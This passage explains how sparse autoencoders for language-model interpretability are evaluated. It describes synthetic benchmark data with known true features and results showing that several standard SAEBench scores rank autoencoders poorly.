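The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features at a time. The formula doesn't ensure that these features match the ones the language model uses, and nobody has a list of the model's features to check them against. Edited image pairs such as synCUB and synCOCO can test whether a feature responds to one attribute, but they can't reveal everything a model represents.

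Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, get around this by generating the activity themselves, without a language model:

1. They create 16,384 true features, each a direction in a space with 768 dimensions. There are far more features than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap.
2. They give each feature a probability of being active. The most common is active in 40 percent of samples and the rarest in 0.05 percent, with a gradual decline in between, as with words in a language.
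3. They arrange 10,880 of the features in trees, in which "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" can't be active together. They also add weak correlations between features.
4. For each sample, they draw which features are active and how strongly, and add up the directions in proportion to their strengths. About 34 features are active at a time.

They then train autoencoders with room for only 4,096 features on 200 million such samples. Even the rarest true feature appears in about 100,000 samples, so it has plenty of examples. But like a rare slice in a classifier's training data, it contributes very little to the average loss, so the autoencoder reduces the loss more by using its limited space for common features.

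Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score an autoencoder by matching each learned feature with the most similar true feature and measuring how well it detects that feature. Their measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The best type of autoencoder reached about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common true features. The score covers only the features the autoencoder learned. It leaves out the 12,000 or more true features the autoencoder had no room for, so an autoencoder could score well and still miss every rare feature.

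Accurate reconstruction also turned out to be a poor sign of correct features. The Matching Pursuit autoencoder, which picks its features one after another, reconstructed the activity best but did poorly at finding the true features. When the researchers made the directions overlap more, its reconstruction improved while its features got worse.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their data a best case because every feature really is a direction, as sparse autoencoders assume. They argue that an autoencoder that fails on these data is unlikely to work on a real language model. But they also calculate that the directions overlap considerably more than trillions of features would in a large modern model, which makes their data harder in that respect. An autoencoder that scores low on their data might therefore do better on such a model.

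### Testing the scores for sparse autoencoders

Synthetic data can also test the scores that researchers use on real language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined scores from SAEBench, the standard collection, including these three:

- *Sparse probing* measures how well a simple classifier can recognise a concept from only a few learned features.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* removes the features that matter most for one class and checks whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes.
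- *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a planted cue. It trains a classifier on data in which, for example, all doctors are men, removes the features most associated with being male, and measures how much of the bias disappears.

Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five types on the synthetic data and compared their scores with how closely their features matched the true ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that a score ranks the autoencoders perfectly:

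| Score | Fewest features used or removed | Middle setting | Most features used or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10, 100 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10, 100 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The sparse probing figures are for concepts that combine two or three true features, as "the letter L" might combine uppercase and lowercase L. Targeted probe perturbation must be measuring something other than whether the autoencoders learned the right features. Its correlations look acceptable at its highest setting, but they were even higher for true features that the autoencoders had no room to learn.

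Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder directly from the true features. Spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders, even when only ten features were removed. This may be because a perfect autoencoder uses just one feature for the cue, so removing nine more may damage the classifier. That would also help explain why the score gets worse when hundreds are removed.

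These two scores failed on a real language model as well as on synthetic data. Chanin trained autoencoders on the activity of Gemma 2 2B and scored them at intervals. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as training went on, as if training made the autoencoders worse. Targeted probe perturbation was also very noisy at some settings. Five runs on the same autoencoder with 50 features removed had a standard deviation of 23 percent of the mean, compared with 0.2 percent for a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both scores.

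Sparse probing did much better, but it can't distinguish good autoencoders from very good ones. With 16 features, almost every autoencoder recognised single true features with over 99 percent accuracy, although the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The synthetic data can't test two other scores in the collection because they need a real language model and real text. One relies on a language model to describe each feature in words, and the other measures how a language model's answers change when features are changed.
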